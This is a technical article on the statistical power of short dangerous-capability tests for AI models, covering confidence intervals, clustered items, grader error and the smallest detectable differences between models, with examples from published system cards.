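# Statistical power of dangerous capability tests with 20 to 100 items

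## Why dangerous capability tests are short and what their scores estimate

A dangerous capability test is a set of questions or tasks that a developer or outside evaluator uses to measure an AI model's ability to help someone cause severe harm, or to cause it on its own. The most common subjects are biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also covers machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. Developers usually run the tests before they release a model, and they publish scores in a document that most call a system card or model report.

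Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections as a precaution, because it could not rule out from the test results that the model could give people with basic technical training significant help with such weapons. Most of the tests behind that decision were "rule-out" tests, in which a score below a set threshold counts as evidence that the model lacks the capability. The non-profit SecureBio, which builds many of the biological tests, argues in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that wrongly concluding a model lacks a dangerous capability is far worse than a false alarm.

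Many dangerous capability tests have only 20 to 100 items (questions or tasks), and some have fewer. With so few items, chance affects scores considerably. The size of this effect determines whether scores can show that two models really differ, that a model is above or below a danger threshold, or that an auditor's score differs from the developer's for reasons other than chance. Short tests have low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size.

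### How many items the tests hold

Published item counts range from eight to several hundred. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 questions about bioweapons knowledge. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe this set as private in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of gene-synthesis screening with ten pathogens as its items. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the fullest set of counts.

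Two of the cyber counts are second-hand, from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). According to the July 2025 edition, Anthropic's cyber suite has 58 capture-the-flag challenges, three simulated networks and 39 challenges from the Cybench benchmark. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver breaks into a prepared system and recovers a hidden string. The 58 challenges fall into five small categories, with four to 22 challenges each. The November edition lists a cyber benchmark of eight challenges by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), probably the one that Google DeepMind uses.

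| Test | Count from | Items | Format | Items public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber challenges of Rodriguez and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | 8 | Interactive tasks | Not stated |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 10 | Design task, several criteria | Not stated |
| CyScenarioBench | OpenAI | 10 | Long multi-step tasks | Not stated |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | 22 | Capture-the-flag | No |
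| Bioweapons knowledge | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 33 | Questions graded by experts | No |
| Cybench | Future of Life Institute | 39 | Capture-the-flag | Yes |
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 41 | Cyber tasks graded by program | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 42 | Programming tasks graded by program | Yes |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI | 60 | Multiple choice | No |
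| ProtocolQA, open-ended | OpenAI | 108 | Short answers | Adapted from a public set |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | 156 (52 groups of 3) | Short answers | No |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | OpenAI | 322 | Multiple choice, several right answers | No, but developers share it |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | 869 | Cyber tasks graded by program and AI judge | Yes |

The VCT, which SecureBio supplies to several developers, is the only large one of the biological question sets. It has nearly ten times as many questions as the bioweapons knowledge set.

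Some developers also omit the number of questions in a test. Anthropic reports VCT scores for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 5 without question counts, and for Opus 4 it also omits the size of its "creative biology" set and of the subset it took from LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) gives counts for two biological sets (108 questions, and 52 protocols with three questions each) but not for the virology and tacit-knowledge sets. The Astra card, published three months later, gives counts of 322 and 60 for what look like the same two sets. They may differ, since Reed and colleagues note that two developers had earlier used a version of the VCT with slightly different questions. Without the number of items, outsiders cannot calculate a score's error, which is one reason the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues apply includes it.

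### Why the sets stay small

The most obvious reason these tests are short is that their questions take expert labour to write. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down laboratory protocols they had used themselves, changing several steps of any that had been published. The scientists then wrote three questions on each protocol, and independent experts reviewed them. Another twelve PhD-level experts took the test to provide a human baseline. The finished test has 156 questions. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is hundreds to thousands of dollars per item for a 50-item test.

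Grading can take as much work as writing the questions, and it has to be repeated for every model. External experts graded the answers to Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions by hand, with a separate rubric for each question, but Anthropic still rated the reliability of the scoring as low. Ten passes through the set would give the experts 330 answers to read.

Agentic tasks, in which the model works by itself with software tools over many steps, can take many hours. In one of OpenAI's expert-supervised cyber assessments, GPT-6 Astra worked for 29 hours before its first success against a browser, then took 12 more to adapt the result to the official release. The assessment had two targets, the browser and an operating system. Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 5 up to 24 hours for each attempt at a protein-prediction task.

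A test can still have many items when each one is a long task. ExploitGym has 869, and known software flaws supplied the raw material. The model has to retrieve a secret string to show that it succeeded, and a second AI system then checks that it used the intended flaw. Biology tests can also be large where laboratory measurements already exist. OpenAI, for example, scores one prediction task against 1,100 measured sequences. Most of the tests that stay small need someone with rare knowledge to write the items, judge the answers, or both.

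Hazardous content and the need for secrecy also limit how long these tests can be. SecureBio points out that a good test should closely follow a specific threat, but that its owner may then have to keep the whole set private and forgo outside scrutiny. OpenAI withholds details of the software in Sandbox Bench because 21 of its 22 flaws were unknown to the public. Presumably the same caution limits who is allowed to write and check items, since few people have both the expertise and the clearance to see them.

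Evaluators also keep items secret so that they don't end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on the answers can score well from memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the score. It built a second set using only vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. Similarly, Anthropic found that models could sometimes score very high on its computational biology tasks for Claude Opus 4 by searching the literature or recalling it. Evaluators therefore cannot add public items to a small private set without risking inflated scores.

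### Two quantities behind one score

One attempt at an item is a run. If a model's chances of solving the four items on a test are 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%, its average score over endless runs on those items would be 60%. This long-run average on a fixed set of items is called the fixed-set score. The score from a single pass through the test may be far from 60%, since the model has about a 7% chance of solving all four items.

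Suppose the test's author took the four items from a large stock of similar ones, on which the model's chances of success average 50%. That 50% is the domain score. Running the four chosen items more times won't reveal it, because their own average is 60%. Another author might have picked items with chances of 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, which would give a fixed-set score of 40% and make the same model look much weaker.

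Some people doubt that the second quantity needs an error bar. They can argue that a developer who runs all 33 questions on a test has taken a census, which has no sampling error. This is right for the fixed-set score. Nobody sampled the items, so the only uncertainty is the model's variation from run to run, which more runs can reduce as far as needed. The argument also holds when a set covers its whole subject. If an authority worried about exactly ten pathogens, a test on those ten would leave none to sample, and Anthropic defines one of its concern levels for the screening test over all ten.

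But hardly anyone cares about the 33 questions for their own sake. Anthropic uses its rule-out tests to support a claim about what the model can do, and an attacker will not keep to the questions that a consultancy's staff happened to write. Likewise, OpenAI's second ExploitBench set would be pointless if only the original 41 flaws mattered. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the tasks in its summary of results as representative subsets of a larger suite. When a score stands for a wider skill, the choice of items is a source of error, and running every item does not remove it.

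A stronger objection is that the items are not a random sample either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that a test's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population, and states this as an assumption. In practice, test developers choose the items. Anthropic, for example, took its 42 programming tasks from a larger benchmark, keeping the valid ones that should take an engineer more than an hour. The random-sampling model accounts for chance variation in which items are drawn but not for bias in how developers choose them, so its error estimate for a domain score is best read as a minimum.

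Items may also come in groups. TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions are based on 52 protocols, and a model that interprets one protocol incorrectly may well fail all three of its questions. The set is therefore statistically equivalent to between 52 and 156 independent items. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the estimated standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

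### How the error of a score divides

A test has n items, and the model attempts each one K times. The model solves a given item with probability x, and each run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score has two sources of error.

Begin with one item. A single run on it has variance x(1 − x), where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Averaging K independent runs divides that by K. The mean of x(1 − x) over all items in the domain is the run variance. The items also differ from one another: x is high for some and low for others, and its variance across the domain is the item variance. Because run-to-run noise averages zero on every item, whatever its difficulty, the two variances simply add. Averaging over n independently drawn items divides the sum by n:

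variance of the score = (item variance + run variance / K) / n

This is the error around the domain score. Adding items reduces the contribution of both terms in the bracket, while adding runs reduces only that of the second. For the fixed-set score, the items are given, so the item variance drops out and leaves run variance / (K × n), with the run variance averaged over the items in the set.

The two errors differ greatly in one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a single data-cleaning task 46 times, and the model succeeded 15 times, or 33%. This score estimates the model's success rate on that task fairly well, with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of about 7 percentage points. But Anthropic used it to gauge the model's ability on software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. For that wider skill, n is 1, and repeating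 the same task does not reduce the error from item variance.

Applying the formula requires knowing how x varies from item to item, and developers seldom publish item-level results. Miller's example assumes that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a model nearly always solves as many items as it nearly always fails. The worked figures from here on use this uniform-difficulty assumption unless otherwise stated. The mean of x is then 1/2 and the mean of x² is 1/3, so the item variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the run variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. At one run per item, two thirds of the error variance is run-to-run noise. Running every item twice cuts the error variance by a third and running every item four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

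For tests marked right or wrong, the assumption of uniform difficulty can be partly checked, because the variance between items and the variance between repeated runs always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the domain score. This total is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.24 at 60%, so the assumption gets it about right for any middling score. How the total divides between the two variances is much less certain. On the creative biology set, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, and its score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Under uniform difficulty, the best of 30 should have come to about 0.97, so the set seems to contain a fair number of questions that the model almost never solves. If each answer was simply right or wrong, a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) that matches both scores has an item variance of about 0.14, compared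 with 0.083 under uniform difficulty. This is one model on one set, but if it is typical, the assumption overstates how much repeated runs reduce the error, and the error that only new items can reduce is larger than the worked figures suggest.

Suppose a developer runs its model once on each item of a 50-item test marked right or wrong, gets 30 right, and reports a score of 60%. Under uniform difficulty, the standard error of this score is 5.8 points as an estimate of the fixed-set score and 7.1 points as an estimate of the domain score. Ten runs per item would reduce these to 1.8 and 4.5 points. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error for estimating the domain score would be 4.1 points.

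The reported 60% could come from a model that always solves the same 30 items and fails the other 20, or from one with a 60% chance on every item. The auditor cannot tell which from the score alone. In the first case, rerunning the items would give 30 correct again, and any other count would mean that the model or the set-up had changed. In the second, a rerun with 26 or 34 correct would be unremarkable. She needs test items to investigate, and the developer may give her all 50, a sample, or none. If it gives her none, she must write her own, which adds the chance variation from drawing new items from the domain to the variation already in the developer's score.

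## The interval around one score at 20 to 100 items

The auditor can calculate a range around the developer's 60% without seeing any items, because the calculation uses only the number correct and the number of items. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, with new items each time, and computed an interval by the same method, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The share that contain it in practice is the method's coverage. On short tests, the most popular method's coverage is often below 95%.

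The true value here is the domain score. If the items are independent draws from the domain and the model attempts each one once, every draw has a chance of ending in a correct answer equal to the domain score. The number correct therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. This holds for any mix of easy and hard items, so the intervals below do not need the uniform-difficulty assumption. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the domain "generalized accuracy". It finds that the ordinary interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

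### Four methods, worked for 30 correct out of 50

Let k be the number correct, n the number of items and p = k/n the observed score, with m again standing for the domain score. The textbook method assumes that the error in p follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and estimates its size from p itself:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. For 30 out of 50, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, and the interval is 60% plus or minus 13.6 points, or 46.4% to 73.6%. Statisticians call this the normal or Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approach a normal distribution. The theorem guarantees 95% coverage only as n approaches infinity.

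The Wilson score interval, which dates from 1927, changes one step. The standard error really depends on m, which nobody knows, and the normal method simply substitutes p. Wilson's method tries every possible m, gives each its own standard error, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 of these standard errors from the observed score. The two ends solve the equation

(p − m)² = 1.96² × m(1 − m)/n

which gives, with z = 1.96,

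[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For the example, z²/(2n) is 0.0384 and the divisor is 1.0768. The centre is 0.6384/1.0768 = 59.3%, the half-width is 13.1 points, and the interval is 46.2% to 72.4%. As a check on the lower limit, a model with a domain score of 46.2% has a standard error of 7.05 points on this test, and adding 1.96 times that, or 13.8 points, gives 60%. The centre is slightly closer to 50% than the observed score is, roughly as if the developer had added four imaginary items and the model had solved two of them. The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut that adds these items and then applies the normal formula. With 32 out of 54, it also gives 46.2% to 72.4%.

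The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the domain score at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 30 or more items correct, and its upper end is the domain score at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 30 or fewer correct. Here the interval runs from 45.2% to 73.6%. Its coverage is at least 95% for every n and every m, and usually higher, so the interval is usually wider than necessary.

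A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a distribution of her beliefs before the test. If she uses a uniform prior, which treats every domain score from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after k correct answers out of n her beliefs follow a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. In the example these are 31 and 21, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 46.1% to 72.4%. Given her prior, she can say that the domain score has a 95% probability of lying in this range. People often read ordinary confidence intervals this way too, but their confidence level describes only how often the method produces intervals that contain the domain score.

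| Method | 30 of 50 | 19 of 20 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 46.4–73.6% | 85.4–104.6% | 95% coverage only as n grows without limit |
| Wilson | 46.2–72.4% | 76.4–99.1% | Coverage near 95%, sometimes below it |
| Clopper–Pearson | 45.2–73.6% | 75.1–99.9% | Coverage of at least 95% always |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 46.1–72.4% | 76.2–98.8% | 95% probability, if the prior is right |

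The choice of method hardly affects the interval for the 50-item test. It matters a good deal for a score of 19 out of 20, where the normal interval extends past 100% and its lower end is nine points higher than the other three methods give.

### How wide the interval is

The next table gives Wilson intervals for four test lengths, with the half-width in brackets. Some scores do not correspond to a whole number of items (50% of 33 items is 16.5), but the formula interpolates smoothly between counts.

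| Items | Score 50% | Score 80% | Score 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.9–70.1% (20.1) | 58.4–91.9% (16.8) | 76.4–99.1% (11.4) |
| 33 | 33.9–66.1% (16.1) | 63.6–90.2% (13.3) | 81.8–98.8% (8.5) |
| 50 | 36.6–63.4% (13.4) | 67.0–88.8% (10.9) | 85.1–98.4% (6.6) |
| 100 | 40.4–59.6% (9.6) | 71.1–86.7% (7.8) | 88.8–97.8% (4.5) |

A model that solves half of a 33-item set could have a domain score anywhere from a third to two thirds. On an eight-item cyber benchmark, four correct answers give an interval of 21.5% to 78.5%, which rules out very little. Intervals around high scores are narrower but lopsided. At 19 out of 20, the interval extends 19 points below the score and four above it.

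The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes about four times as many items. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculated that at a true rate of 80%, an Agresti–Coull interval needs 61 cases for a half-width of ten percentage points and 245 for five. Of the dangerous capability tests listed earlier, only the VCT and ExploitGym have at least 245 items.

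Tests that award partial credit have slightly narrower intervals, because fractional scores vary less than a mixture of zeros and ones with the same average. The binomial formulas therefore overstate the standard error for these tests. Miller noticed this in the intervals published for the Llama 3 models and recommends calculating the standard error from the item scores. A reader who has only the average can still use the width of the binomial interval as a cautious upper bound.

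### Whether the intervals capture the truth as often as they should

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), tested the methods on simulated tests whose true scores they knew. They drew 100 true scores evenly between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which makes 80,000 simulated tests. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true score, and repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds. Even at 100 items, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. It did worse on shorter tests. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the observed results thousands of times and takes the interval from their spread, also did worse. Wilson and Bayesian intervals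 stayed close to the stated level at every length.

The normal interval fails when a model gets every item right or every item wrong, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. Bowyer and colleagues found cases of this on a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-question mathematics competition. GPT-6 Astra's 100% on the 41 items of ExploitBench would be another if it means 41 correct out of 41. The normal interval would then be 100% to 100%, while Wilson's would be 91.4% to 100%. The normal interval also fails at zero correct, the result a developer hopes for on a rule-out test.

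Near-perfect scores explain much of the lost coverage. A model with a domain score of 95% gets every item right on a 20-item test 36% of the time. The normal interval then shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the domain score. Anglin estimated the coverage in this case at 66% by simulation, and exact calculation gives 64%.

The normal 95% interval is also unreliable for middling scores. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its exact coverage and found that it changes erratically with the number of items. For a true score of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 items, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. The jumps occur because the number correct must be a whole number. With 18 items, a model with a true score of 50% gets at least 13 or at most 5 correct about 10% of the time, and the normal intervals for all those counts exclude 50%.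 Wilson's interval for 13 out of 18 still includes 50%, and its coverage for the same test and true score is 96.9%. The usual textbook advice is to trust the normal formula when one expects at least five or ten successes and as many failures. This does not help much, because a 40-item test with a true score of 50% has 20 expected successes and 20 expected failures, yet coverage is still only 91.9%.

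Miller still recommends the normal formula for tests with a large number of questions, and it is arguably good enough whenever its assumptions hold. Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute this, but they argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a given n is large enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to run and work as well on long tests. The 30-of-50 example supports both sides, since the normal and Wilson intervals differ there by about a point at the top and less at the bottom. The normal formula causes problems mainly at high and low scores, which are common on dangerous capability tests.

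The Bayesian interval's good results in these simulations are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because the true scores were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. A Bayesian interval always has the right average coverage when its prior matches the truth. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true scores from other distributions, the result was weaker, though the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones and often did better.

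Wilson's interval has broader support. Brown and colleagues recommend it (or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior) for 40 items or fewer. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends it for pass/fail scores on 15 to 100 items, after simulations that included random subsets of real benchmark results. The paper also strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items.

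Sources agree less about very short tests. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, says Wilson's interval has near-nominal coverage from as few as three attempts. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 items, which seems the wiser policy. With three attempts and a true success rate of 6%, the coverage of Wilson's interval is only 83%. An evaluator with eight items who wants guaranteed coverage should use Clopper–Pearson and accept a wider interval. On the 50-item test, it is about two points wider.

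### Items that share a protocol or scenario

All four methods assume independent items, so their intervals come out too narrow for grouped items such as those of TroubleshootingBench. How much too narrow depends on the size of the groups and on the intra-class correlation ρ, the share of the total variance in results that lies between groups. It is 0 if grouping makes no difference and 1 if a model always passes or fails a whole group. With B items in each group, clustering multiplies the variance of the score by the design effect:

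design effect = 1 + (B − 1)ρ

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of items, which goes into the interval formula in place of n.

Suppose the 50 items in the example are ten scenarios with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 50 items carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. The Wilson interval around 60% widens from 46–72% to 40–77%. This interval is still slightly too narrow, because ten groups are too few to estimate precisely how much groups differ. Anglin corrects for this by multiplying the effective number of items by (1.96/t)², where t is the two-sided 95% cut-off of Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. For ten groups, t is 2.26, the effective number falls to 17, and the interval becomes 37–79%.

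Developers of dangerous capability tests do not publish ρ, so outsiders have to use a value from other tests. One source is Miller's measurements on three public benchmarks. Clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, the reading test with about 16 questions per passage, by 1.88 on MGSM, where each mathematics question appears in ten languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. The square of each ratio is the design effect. If the groups were of equal size, the three values of ρ would be about 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for a new test, but only a guess. With ρ at 0.3, the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench, three per protocol, would count as about 98 independent questions.

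Larger groups of related results widen the interval more. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, ran repeated trials with the same prompt, game and history of play. Accounting for this grouping made the intervals for single models a median of 4.1 times wider than Wilson intervals, and the interval for all models pooled 7.6 times wider. Repeated runs of a test item also form a group, so running each of 50 items ten times does not give 500 independent results.

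An evaluator who ignores strong clustering can be badly overconfident. In Anglin's simulations, with about 30 texts from each person, a true rate of 90% and ρ near 0.11, a nominal 95% interval that ignored the grouping contained the true rate about 65% of the time. The corrections for effective number and for few groups brought coverage back to roughly 95%. A year earlier, however, Bowyer and colleagues had found in their clustered simulations that Miller's correction still gave too little coverage on small tests. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group reached the right coverage, and it again had the advantage of assuming exactly the process that generated the data. Both remedies require results by group, so the auditor cannot use them if she sees only "30 of 50".

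Test authors can avoid part of the problem by writing more scenarios with fewer questions on each. With 400 texts and ρ at 0.1, Anglin found a half-width of 4.3 points for groups of ten and 9.3 points for groups of 50. In a biology test, though, a new scenario probably costs more to write than extra questions on an existing one.

### Wrong answer keys and grader error

None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the marking. If two of the 30 answers in a key are wrong and the model answers both questions correctly, its score falls by 6.7 points. On the 50-item test, two such errors would turn a deserved 64% into the reported 60%. A wrong answer in the key can also raise a score, when the model happens to make the same mistake, but a strong model will more often lose marks. This is dangerous in a rule-out test because it understates the model's capability. Adding items does not correct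 the error if the share of wrong answers in the key stays the same. Ten times as many items would make the interval about two thirds narrower but leave it around the same wrong value.

People who write small specialised tests often check their answer keys carefully, which helps, but each remaining error affects the score more in a short test. Statistical screening can find some of these errors. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate each item's difficulty from test results. NIST illustrates the method with 22 models on a public science benchmark and suggests that the estimates can help evaluators spot problematic questions. This could be harder for a private biology test, which may never have results from 22 models in one place.

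Graders who judge free-text answers sometimes fail correct answers and pass incorrect ones. Suppose a grader passes 90% of the answers that should pass and 10% of those that shouldn't. A model whose true score is 60% will then average 58%, which is a harmless shift. But a model whose true score is 95% will average 86%, and one whose true score is 5% will average 14%. The binomial interval accounts for the random scatter that such a grader adds, but it doesn't correct for the shift in the average.

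More developers now use a language model as the grader. Arawjo shows that high agreement with human markers on a sample, a common defence of this practice, is not enough. In simulated comparisons of pass/fail scores, higher agreement reduced false findings but did not eliminate them, and on rating scales false findings were most common when agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual standards. His remedy is prediction-powered inference, in which humans mark a random sample of the answers and the analyst uses the average gap between human and machine marks to correct the machine's overall score. If the machine passes 33 of 50 answers (66%), and on a random 25 of them the experts pass two fewer than it did, the simplest version of the correction subtracts eight points and gives 58%. The interval must then widen to include the uncertainty of the correction. Arawjo's software requires at least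 50 machine-marked items and 15 human labels, so many dangerous capability tests are too short for it.

The correction also assumes that the human marks are correct. Anglin notes that experts can reasonably disagree and sometimes make mistakes, and Anthropic rated the reliability of expert scoring on its 33 bioweapons questions as low. Correcting a machine grader against those marks would add the experts' errors to the score.

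## The smallest difference between two models that a short test can show

System cards usually show a new model's score next to those of earlier models, and readers take the gap as a sign of how much capability has grown. Both scores have a margin of error, so the gap between them is more uncertain than either score.

An evaluator comparing two models can report a difference when the models are equally capable (a false alarm, or type I error) or miss a difference that exists (a type II error). By convention, she accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and wants at least 80% power, which means missing a real difference at most 20% of the time. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that the test can detect with that power at that false alarm rate.

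It follows from the standard error of the gap, or SE. If the models are equal, the observed gap stays within 1.96 SE of zero in 95% of repetitions, so the evaluator reports a difference only when the gap is larger than that. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 SE, half of the observed gaps would fall short of the cut-off and the power would be only 50%. For 80% power the true gap must be another 0.84 SE larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre:

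minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

This convention allows four times as many misses as false alarms, which is an odd choice for tests where, as SecureBio argues, a miss is far worse. An evaluator who accepted false alarms 20% of the time could use 1.28 instead of 1.96 and detect gaps about a quarter smaller. The figures below use the usual 5% false alarm rate.

### When only the two averages are known

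An outsider normally has only the two published averages, so she must treat the scores as independent and add their variances. If both models score near 50% and run once on each of n items, each average has a variance of 0.25/n, so the difference has a variance of 0.5/n and a standard error of 0.707/√n. Multiplying by 2.80 gives a minimum detectable difference of 1.98/√n, which is 44 percentage points with 20 items, 28 with 50 and 20 with 100.

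Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap, as some readers do, is too strict a test for a difference between models. On a 50-item test with scores near 50%, two normal intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 28 points apart, but a gap of 20 points is significant at the 5% level. "Significant" here means only that equally capable models would rarely produce a gap this large.

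The smallest detectable difference is largest when scores are near 50%. For two models near 90%, the same formula gives 17 points with 50 items, but a model at 90% can gain at most 10 points.

### Comparing the models item by item

When both models attempt the same items, an evaluator who has the item-level results can detect smaller differences by using a paired comparison. She subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item and averages the differences. An item that is hard for both models lowers both scores without changing the gap between them. Miller recommends paired comparisons whenever item-level results are available.

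Let x_A and x_B be the two models' chances of solving a given item. The variance of the paired gap is

[Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) + (run variance of A + run variance of B)/K] / n

where K is again the number of runs per item. The covariance term measures how far the two models find the same items hard. Under uniform difficulty each item variance is 1/12 and each run variance 1/6. If the correlation between x_A and x_B is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24, and the first three terms come to 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. The minimum detectable difference is therefore

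2.80 × √[(1/12 + 1/(3K)) / n]

The table gives the results in percentage points. The last row is the length of OpenAI's version of the VCT.

| Items | Unpaired, one run | Paired, one run | Paired, ten runs | Paired, endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 | 40 | 21 | 18 |
| 33 | 34 | 31 | 17 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 26 | 14 | 11 |
| 100 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 322 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Pairing helps little when each item is run only once. Most of the noise then comes from run-to-run variation, which is unrelated between the two models even on the same item. Pairing removes only the variation from item difficulty that the models share, so it helps more once repeated runs have reduced the noise. On a 50-item test with ten runs per item, the smallest detectable difference is 14 points with pairing and would be 18 without it.

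The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. Successive models from one developer share much of their training, so the difficulty of each item is probably more strongly correlated between them. At a correlation of 0.8, the smallest detectable difference on 50 items falls to 24 points with one run, 10 with ten runs and 7 with unlimited runs. It rises again if items share a protocol or scenario, because the differences between the models on those items tend to be correlated.

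Miller's November 2024 paper gives a paired variance of 1/9, where the correct value is 1/12. He starts from an unpaired variance of 1/6 and a covariance of 1/24. Subtracting twice the covariance halves the variance, but he states a reduction of one third. The error affects his best-known recommendation, that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. He bases this on a calculation that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, but with the correct variance it takes about 727. In another example, with 198 questions, he calculates that going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8.

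Both 969 and 727 items are too few to detect a 3-point gap in most dangerous capability tests, because both figures assume no run-to-run noise. That assumption can hold when an evaluator can read the model's probability for each answer directly, but a model that reasons at length or works with tools gives no such probability. With one run per item and otherwise the same assumptions, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 3,600 items.

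An evaluator with item-level results can estimate these variances instead of assuming them. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this with the results of nine models on 35 medical benchmarks, and found average minimum detectable differences from 0.7 to 9.2 points. The smallest was for summarising doctor-patient conversations, and the largest was for classifying texts as racially biased or not. The narrower spread of partial-credit scores probably explains part of the contrast. These figures don't support the significance of the differences between the models, although the researchers say they do, because a minimum detectable difference describes what a benchmark could detect. Each observed gap still has to be compared with its own standard error.

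### At least six items must change

The formulas so far rely on the normal approximation. McNemar's test gives an exact answer when each model is run once and each item is marked right or wrong. It ignores items that both models solve or both fail, since these don't show which model is better. If the models are equally capable, each remaining item is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose all the disagreements favour the new model. With five disagreements, the chance of a result this one-sided in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, which is not significant at the 5% level. With six, it is 3.1%. The evaluator therefore needs at least six items to change, all in the same direction, to report a significant difference. Six items are 30 percentage points on a 20-item test, 12 on a 50-item test and 6 on a 100-item test.

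These are the smallest observed gaps that can count as significant, but the true gap has to be larger for the evaluator to find it reliably. Even if a new model never failed an item that the old one solved, it would need a true lead of about 15 percentage points on a 50-item test to gain six or more items 80% of the time.

Most pairs of models disagree in both directions, and then six items are not enough. If one item favors the lower-scoring model, at least eight must favor the other for the difference to be significant, and if two items favor the lower-scoring model, at least ten must favor the other. Under the assumptions behind the paired table, two equally good models would disagree on about 21 of 50 items. A significant result would then need a split of at least 16 to 5, a gap of 22 percentage points.

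Suppose a successor to the model with 30 correct answers scores 36 on the invented 50-item test. If it solved the same 30 items and six more, the improvement is significant. If it solved ten new items but failed four of the old ones, the score is still 36, but equally capable models would produce a split at least this uneven 18% of the time. A reader who has only the two totals cannot tell these cases apart.

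A short test cannot show improvement over a model that already scores close enough to the maximum. If a model answers 45 of 50 items correctly, even a perfect successor can beat it by only five items, and with one run each, that difference is too small to establish that the successor is better.

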